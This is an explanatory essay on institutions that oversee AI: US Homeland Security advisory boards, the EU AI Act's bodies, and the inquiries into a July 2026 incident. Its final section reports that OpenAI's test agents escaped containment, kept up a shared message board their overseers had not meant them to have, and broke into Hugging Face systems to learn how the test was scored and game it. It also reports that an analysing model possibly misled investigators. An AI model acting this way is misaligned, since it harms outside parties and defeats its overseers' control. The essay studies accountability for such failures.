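President Joe Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to create the board in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) limits the board's duties to giving the Secretary of Homeland Security information, advice and recommendations. The board covered the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, finance and food. It could therefore discuss whether a pipeline operator should rely on a chatbot, but developers did not have to show it new models before release.

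SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists the 22 members chosen by Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time. Thirteen ran companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Adobe, Cisco, Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman. Three were public officials, namely the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser. The other six came from civil society and academia, and included the heads of two civil rights organisations and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

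Companies held a majority of the seats, and most of those companies sold AI or the equipment to run it. No bank, hospital, electricity supplier or water company had a seat, though the board's advice covered their industries.

The board answered to Mayorkas, who also chaired it. He had no vote, but he picked the vice chair, could remove any member, and received all the board's advice.

The board first met in May 2024 and planned to meet quarterly. Mayorkas said afterwards that members had described civil rights as "part and parcel" of safety, according to GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’ of AI*. This suggests that the board at least discussed the civil rights groups' concerns, although the account comes from Mayorkas, who chaired it.

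### Objections to the membership

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, responded to the list of board members by writing, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that she particularly objected to OpenAI's presence. The comparison is a little unfair because the board could neither approve nor block a model. But it could influence what the government regarded as good practice, which matters to companies that may later have to follow it.

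Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, complained that developers of closed models would profit if the board advised against open models, which anyone can download and modify. He worried that these developers could present such advice as a safety measure, according to ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation on Homeland Security AI*. When Mayorkas announced the members, he said it was "very important" to include the technology's key developers because they have so much power over it.

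That is a reasonable argument for inviting OpenAI, but it also applies to Meta, which had released some of the leading open models. Mayorkas told reporters he had deliberately left out "social media companies", according to DailyAI. His explanation isn't entirely convincing, since Alphabet owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. The board could have up to 35 members, so Mayorkas had 13 spare seats and could have given one to an open-source developer with no social network.

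The Ars Technica article also questioned whether the members meant the same thing by "AI". Delta's chief executive spoke about crew planning and predicting turbulence, applications that have little in common with ChatGPT. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) does not resolve this, because it defines AI broadly enough to include both.

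### The framework of November 2024

The board's main product was the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure", which the department published on 14 November 2024, nine days after the presidential election. According to the announcement in Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*, the board identified the need for the guidance and debated its contents.

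The framework covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install them. It ranks risks on four levels, which Baker McKenzie sets out. The lowest includes a fault that interrupts service to a local population, and the highest includes AI that significantly helps someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. Five groups then get their own recommendations, of which these are examples:

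| Group | What the framework asked of it |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, protect data centres, watch for unusual activity, and give customers a clear way to report harm |
| AI developers | Test models for dangerous capabilities and bias, watch for unusual activity, and support independent assessments of higher-risk models |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep people involved in important decisions, tell the public how they use AI, and share performance data with developers |
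| Civil society | Help write standards, research ways to test AI, and educate policymakers and the public |
| Government | Fund safety research, improve standards through laws and regulation, and avoid discriminatory uses of AI |

All of this was voluntary. The request for independent assessments comes closest to oversight of frontier AI, but developers could decide which models were risky enough to need one. Thacker's fear about open models does not seem to have come true, at least judging by Baker McKenzie's summary, which includes no advice against using them.

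Dividing the work like this can prevent gaps, because each group knows what the others should be doing. But cloud providers and developers are both responsible for watching for unusual activity, which could lead to a volunteer's dilemma, in which each waits for the other to act.

Mayorkas expected the board's members to follow the framework in their own organisations and hoped that others would copy them. The board had no mandate to check whether members followed it. He could have asked the 13 chief executives to report publicly on their progress after a year, but by then he had left office and the board no longer existed.

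The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) predicted that the recommendations might become an industry standard even if the government lost interest. This is possible but would be hard to verify, because many of the recommendations describe ordinary good security. A company that already vets its suppliers could claim to follow much of the framework without changing anything.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

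The Department of Homeland Security had another joint panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that was much more willing to criticise a powerful company. Biden ordered its creation in May 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents. The department's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) allowed up to 20 standing members, including officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and other federal bodies, and security experts from the private sector. A federal official chaired the board, and the deputy chair came from the private sector. The charter reserved no seats for civil society, so the panel was joint only between government and industry.

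Its first two reviews covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software and the extortion group Lapsus$. After the second, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, in which criminals take over a victim's phone number. The commission's chairwoman said it was following the panel's recommendation, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), published by CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the panel. The AI board has no comparable example of its advice leading to a rule change.

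The third review covered Microsoft. In summer 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into its Exchange Online email service and stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to CIO Dive. They also got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024. Its executive summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), concludes that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blames a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and calls the company's security culture inadequate. The panel urged Microsoft to publish its plans for fundamental security reforms.

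Later the same month, Mayorkas appointed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to the AI board, which advises the department on AI security. The department's other panel had just told Microsoft to overhaul its security culture.

### Evidence and publication

Neither body could force a company to hand over documents. About 100 companies and other organisations voluntarily helped the Cyber Safety Review Board with its first two reviews. The Biden administration wanted Congress to give the panel a limited power to issue subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) when cooperation failed. Only the federal members would have voted on using it, so that no executive could demand a competitor's files.

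The Microsoft review probably managed without this power partly because the hackers had stolen from federal agencies, and its federal members could learn a good deal from those agencies. An oversight board for frontier AI would rarely have that advantage.

The panel was also less free to publish than the Microsoft report might suggest. Its reports went to the president and were covered by a presidential privilege, so the public could see a version only after the privilege was waived. The panel also needed a company's written consent to publish that company's non-public information. But the secretary had to pass each report to the president unaltered, and members who disagreed could attach a minority report. These rules made it hard for the department to soften a finding, although the president could still keep it secret.

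The AI board's founding notice included no such protections. The board advised the secretary, and the notice gave it no right to publish anything itself or record a dissent. The department exempted both bodies from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and open their records.

### Conflicts of interest

Private-sector members of the Cyber Safety Review Board served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. They counted as special government employees, so they had to disclose their finances and obey federal conflict-of-interest laws, some with criminal penalties. If a review involved a member's employer or one of its competitors, the department's career ethics lawyers decided whether the member had to withdraw. These rules should have kept Heather Adkins, a board member and Google vice president, out of the Microsoft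 review. Members who withdrew did not count towards the quorum, so their absence could not block a vote.

Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, thought this was not enough. He complained in MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board* that neither Congress nor the public could see how the panel selected its industry members or decided who should withdraw. He also thought companies might refuse to share information with a panel of their competitors. The Microsoft report lists the members who took part, which addresses some of his complaint. The panel could have addressed more of it by publishing the reason for each withdrawal.

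The AI board's members, by contrast, were "representatives" and not special government employees, so Sam Altman could openly speak for OpenAI. This makes some sense for a body that gives general advice, because a strict conflict-of-interest rule would have excluded most of the people who knew how the models worked. But it left no remedy for the problem Thacker raised. If the board had discussed whether infrastructure operators should use open models, the makers of closed models could have taken part in the discussion and voted.

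### How both boards lost their members

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. At the time, the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had hacked at least nine telecommunications companies.

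Huffman's memo said the dismissals were meant to stop the misuse of resources and make sure the department's work put national security first, and it invited the dismissed members to reapply. A spokesperson was blunter, telling The Record that the department would no longer tolerate committees that tried to undermine its mission, "the President's agenda or Constitutional rights of Americans" (*Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*).

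The argument about resources is weak for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had a budget of $3.2 million, seven staff and unpaid members. Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, made a better argument, that Trump's new leadership should be able to decide the panel's future, including who sat on it and whether it was the best way to investigate cyberattacks. New governments usually choose their own advisers, but the charter let private members stay until their successors arrived, so the department could have replaced them without interrupting an investigation.

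Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's other committees, thought the motive was purely political. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he warned that the new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear, which he said was contrary to how the department had run them in the past. Brian Harrell, a former official at the department, accepted that most such committees are political but saw nothing wrong with it. He told The Record that the administration needed "ideological synergies" to reduce risks quickly. A body that helps carry out policy may need them, but an investigator who shares the government's ideology may be slow to notice the government's mistakes.

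In March the Department of Homeland Security abolished the AI board and seven other bodies. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) describes the terminations as in the department's best interest and cites Trump's February order to find and close unnecessary committees. The notice gives no separate reason for closing the AI board. It took effect on 7 March, six days before it was officially published.

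### One secretary's decision

The Cyber Safety Review Board and the AI board both began with a presidential order, but their legal basis was the same section of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary set up advisory committees. The Cyber Safety Review Board's charter let the secretary close it at any time, and the AI board's members served "at the pleasure of the Secretary". The secretary didn't have to prove misconduct or ask Congress, so an acting secretary could dismiss the members of both boards on his first day, five days before the Senate confirmed Kristi Noem to the post.

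People had foreseen this. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued that only a body protected from both markets and changes of government could take a long view of cyber risks. The department itself had drafted a bill to establish the panel in law. Two days after the dismissals, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, again asked Congress to pass such a law and make the panel independent of the department. With a law in place, the panel could still have been short of money, but the secretary could not have abolished it alone.

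The March notice did not include the Cyber Safety Review Board, so the board still formally existed, although it had no members. In May 2025 a group of senators asked the department to appoint new members, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). The board's charter was due to lapse that September unless the secretary renewed it.

The end of the AI board probably hurt civil society more than the developers. Federal News Network pointed out when the department announced the board that its members included the heads of all four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum. Those companies kept the Forum, and the government has since made new voluntary arrangements with the industry, such as the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse described in McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The civil rights groups lost a regular meeting with the company heads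 and the secretary who advised on the use of their AI.

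## The bodies created by the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI oversight bodies are harder to abolish than the two Homeland Security boards were, because they are based on a statute, the AI Act, and closing them would take a new law. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it leaves decisions to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. Three other bodies advise the Commission.

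National governments sit on the AI Board, companies and civil society share an advisory forum, and independent experts make up a scientific panel. None of these bodies is fully joint, because each includes only some of these groups.

### Who appoints each body and what it may do

| Body | Who appoints the members | What it may see | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission employs its staff | Developers' documents and, in an evaluation, the model itself | Investigate developers and enforce the rules on the Commission's behalf |
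| AI Board | Each member state sends one representative | The AI Office's reports on its investigations | Advise the Commission and help national authorities coordinate |
| Advisory forum | The Commission | What the Board and the Commission choose to share | Give opinions at their request |
| Scientific panel | The Commission | Confidential material, including information the Commission requests for it | Warn the AI Office about a model and advise on evaluations |

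Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A national authority concerned about a model can ask the Commission to step in, but can't itself fine the developer under those rules. The Commission's AI Office also runs the AI Board's secretariat and attends the Board's meetings without a vote.

The forum's members serve two-year terms. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three European standards organisations hold five permanent seats, under Article 67 as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu.

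The scientific panel has 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* links to their biographies and declarations of interest, so outsiders can look for ties to developers. Member states had some influence over the panel's make-up because the Commission needed their approval for its rules. Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that they used this influence to obtain quotas. Experts from the EU and four neighbouring countries get 48 of the seats, and each member state gets at least one if it has a qualified candidate.

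Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, worried that quotas would keep out people with direct experience of testing advanced models. The final list eases that worry somewhat, since it includes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the response to Microsoft's test in India.

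### From a suspicion to a fine

Suppose several panel members suspect that a newly released model can break into hospital computer systems with little human help, and that its developer has underestimated the danger. They can propose a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires support from at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. This threshold stays the same however many members take part, so being absent has the same effect as voting against the alert.

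The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. If the panel lacks evidence, it can submit a justified request under Article 91 for the Commission to obtain documents from the developer.

The AI Office then informs the AI Board, and under Article 90 the Commission "may" investigate (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission therefore doesn't have to open a case even if 31 experts agree that a model is dangerous. It can also investigate without an alert.

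An investigation would probably begin with a request for information. The Commission must tell the developer why it is asking, what it wants, by when, and what fine it could impose for a false or incomplete answer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can consult the Board and then evaluate the model with help from outside experts, who may include panel members.

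The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the developer to provide access for this evaluation. The law firm CMS described draft rules that would extend access to source code, model weights and the servers that host the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. With access to the model, the AI Office could run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's results.

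If the evaluation confirms a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can therefore stop a model's distribution, but only after release, because developers don't need its approval to put a model on the market. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case.

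The Commission can also fine developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* gives the maximum as 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine developers for refusing access or giving misleading answers, which gives them a reason not to hide bad results.

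Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before it decides on a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. Microsoft faced no known penalty for reportedly skipping its joint review with OpenAI, so such a fine is an improvement, but a developer might lose more by delaying an important model for several months. The developer would probably worry more about an order to withdraw the model. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

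The process could also be very slow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules with a five-year time limit for fines. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years, by which time the model that prompted the alert would be long obsolete.

### Who wrote the code of practice

Whether the developer in this example broke the law would depend on what its duties require in practice. If a model poses a systemic risk (a risk of harm on a very large scale), its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties are broad, so on 10 July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice with more specific ways to meet them.

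The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The independent experts who wrote the code produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and invited written comments from the participants. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, part of the privileged access that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about. The workshops had a practical justification, since developers knew best which tests they could run, but rights groups that weren't in the room couldn't rebut what developers told the experts.

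Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the law, but must show its compliance another way. One clear benefit of signing is that the Commission has to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

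The campaigners thought lobbying had weakened the code, but other civil society groups now want the Commission to enforce it in full. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for this and object that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a stricter code would have the same weakness.

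Developers that signed the code can still discuss it in a taskforce of signatories. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting covered the chapters on safety and copyright. By November 2026, the advisory forum had met only twice.

### What the July 2026 amendments moved

The July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, brought more of the products that use general-purpose models under the AI Office. Mondaq describes the Office's responsibility as exclusive where the same company or corporate group made both the product and the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

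The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT. If a French start-up builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, French authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the tool treats women unfairly, each authority might expect the other to investigate, which is a typical weakness of divided oversight. The start-up can report OpenAI through a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, but this helps only if it notices the problem and is willing to accuse its supplier.

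The AI Office's simplest tool for products is fairly weak. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request for information about an AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. The AI Office must issue a formal decision to put more pressure on the company.

Still, moving work to Brussels may have been the realistic choice. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be the single point of contact, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Omnibus also gave national authorities more time to prepare by postponing rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for those inside regulated products, August 2028 (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

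### Meetings and publications

The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024, before the Act took effect. The AI Board held its first official meeting that September (tportal, *Odbor za umjetnu inteligenciju započeo s radom na prihvaćanju AI-ja u Uniji*) and its tenth on 18 November 2026, so it has met about once every three months.

In 2026 Cyprus and then Ireland chaired the AI Board while they held the EU's six-month rotating presidency. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that members have endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair for two years. The two-year term should help if an investigation lasts longer than a presidency.

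The same summary lists the meeting's topics, from AI incidents to road tests of autonomous vehicles, but doesn't record who argued for what, so outsiders can't tell whether any government pressed the AI Office to act faster. Much of the agenda was about getting European industry to use more AI, so the people who discuss incidents at these meetings also have a stake in wider adoption.

The advisory forum started much later. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later civil society groups were still asking who had been selected (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). The Commission appointed the forum and the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It chose 174 forum members from more than 700 applicants.

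ECNL, a nonprofit that works on civil society's legal rights, has a member on the forum. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), it complains that the delay made the forum miss the discussions in early 2026 on the Omnibus and on guidelines for high-risk AI. So the EU moved supervision between authorities without formal advice from the one body where the Act guarantees civil society a role.

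In November the forum elected as co-chairs Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. Members also considered whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. The forum must publish an annual report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

The scientific panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. It met again on 9 October to discuss AI models that had escaped their developers' control, how easily people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

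The AI Office chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and he is also listed as a member of the panel. He has only one vote in 60, but his dual role makes the panel slightly less independent of the office it is supposed to warn from outside.

### The first requests for information

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and it first used these powers that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests by then in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so the earlier date is more likely.

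The Commission sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on external evaluations because, Virkkunen said, the models had become so advanced that assessing them took a lot of expertise and time.

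At first the Commission named no recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

That autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked other organisations' systems. It asked how many there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relies on anonymous sources, and a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

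Any such case would raise an unsettled legal question, because the incidents happened during tests and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply to testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts disagree, the Commission will have little power over a developer when people understand its new model least.

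Accounts also differ on what the Commission knew. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Perhaps the Commission knew before Parliament did.

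### A voice without a vote

Civil society groups can advise the Commission through the advisory forum, but they can't make decisions. Nonprofits hold 36 of the forum's 174 appointed seats, about a fifth, and the forum gives opinions only when the Board or the Commission asks for them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wonders whether the Commission will treat the forum as "box-ticking".

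Outside the forum, their options are even narrower. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover model developers' duties, so a rights group can't use it to report that a developer failed to test a dangerous model. A company that builds products on the model can complain through a separate channel, and engineers and other insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool.

In the system's defence, a single public decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a large board. If the Commission ignores an alert, nobody has to work out which of 60 experts or 27 governments was responsible. The European Parliament can question the Commission and, in an extreme case, dismiss it. According to the European Parliament, a working group of its members has already heard from the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli. Developers can challenge fines in court. These checks are closer to accountability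 in Bovens's sense than anything the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum offers.

Giving the forum a vote might not help civil society much. Nonprofits would need more than 50 allies for a majority, and companies would be able to vote on penalties for themselves or their competitors.

The defence is weaker when the Commission does nothing. A developer can ask the Court of Justice to review a fine, but a rights group would find it much harder to get a court to intervene if the Commission never opens a case.

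The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so a case against OpenAI could affect those negotiations. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, thinks the first three to six months could shape enforcement for years. The Commission was still assessing replies four months after enforcement began.

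A duty to respond, like the one Meta has towards its Oversight Board, would give civil society more influence while leaving the Commission clearly in charge. The Commission could be required to publish its reasons for acting or not acting on a qualified alert within 30 days, leaving out details that would help attackers. Parliament and rights groups would then know when the experts had issued an alert, and could question the Commission's reasons if it did not investigate.

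## Who examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they had escaped the environment meant to contain them. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Over the next five months, the attack was examined by two companies, two research groups, a UN panel and several government bodies, which had very different powers.

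| Who examined the attack | On whose authority | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own | Changes to its own systems |
| OpenAI | Its own | A halt to its own tests, training and releases |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's invitation | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | The UN General Assembly's | Nothing |
| Senate inquiry | The US Senate's | Testimony and documents |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | US consumer protection law | Testimony and documents; it can also sue |
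| California's attorney general | State law | Nothing directly, but a court can grant the orders he requests |
| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Documents, fines and the withdrawal of a model, if the Act covers escapes from tests |

### How two sets of records identified the attacker

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Outside forensic specialists helped it investigate, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.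 Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem before the end of the month.

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's research systems led it to investigate, and it found files containing Hugging Face login credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

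The companies could make this connection because each had records that the other lacked. Hugging Face couldn't see inside OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI hadn't noticed that its agents were inside Hugging Face. A second investigator with a copy of only one company's records would have been much less useful.

In its first public statement about the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review with external advisers. The advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike, which worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers. Everyone involved in the review therefore answered to OpenAI.

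OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, was nonetheless fairly candid. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, after another alert, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity then overwhelmed a shared service, which OpenAI took offline on 5 July after finding that someone or something had gained administrator access. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 11 July its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

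Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack. They didn't, partly because the people who noticed something odd either lacked all the relevant information or didn't think it serious enough to stop work. Reviewers arrived weeks later, when they could only explain the failure.

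### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack together and published a single report, written by two METR staff members and one from Redwood. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, instead refers to reports from two firms.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they asked about gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of individual agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine researchers.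 They could not run the main model behind the attack or take data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

Wijk and his colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's staff thought the agents were looking for material such as the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scoring system. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' incentive to attack.

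OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records because many were far too long to read. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. This is an unusually direct example of a common-cause failure, because a model used in the attack also helped analyse the evidence. Another developer's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to process its secrets.

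OpenAI had considerable control over what the investigators examined. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had requested. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's plans to prevent another one. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

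OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they marked.

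In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also shows that refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent, since METR still needs developers to invite it again.

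### What public bodies could add

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief about the incident on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the shared service in July, but the agents built a new one within days. The panel called the incident an early warning of one way humans could lose control of AI. It also warned that people's success in stopping these agents is no assurance that they could stop more capable ones.

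The panel's facts, at least in this summary, closely match those in OpenAI's report, so the panel's independence makes its judgement more valuable but does little to confirm OpenAI's account. If OpenAI had left out an important event, the panel would probably have missed it too.

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand material that no invited reviewer saw. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so the attack did not prompt the investigation. In mid-October the FTC sent legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that they cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also wants testimony from top executives and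 marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

OpenAI neither invited the FTC nor pays for its work, which gives the agency an advantage over METR. But the FTC is looking for possible consumer protection violations, and a company could run a reckless test without misleading its customers. Engadget notes that Ferguson belongs to a White House AI task force that seems more interested in American leadership of the industry than in regulation. The Senate inquiry can go beyond consumer protection and question executives in public, but a Senate committee can't order a developer to stop a test.

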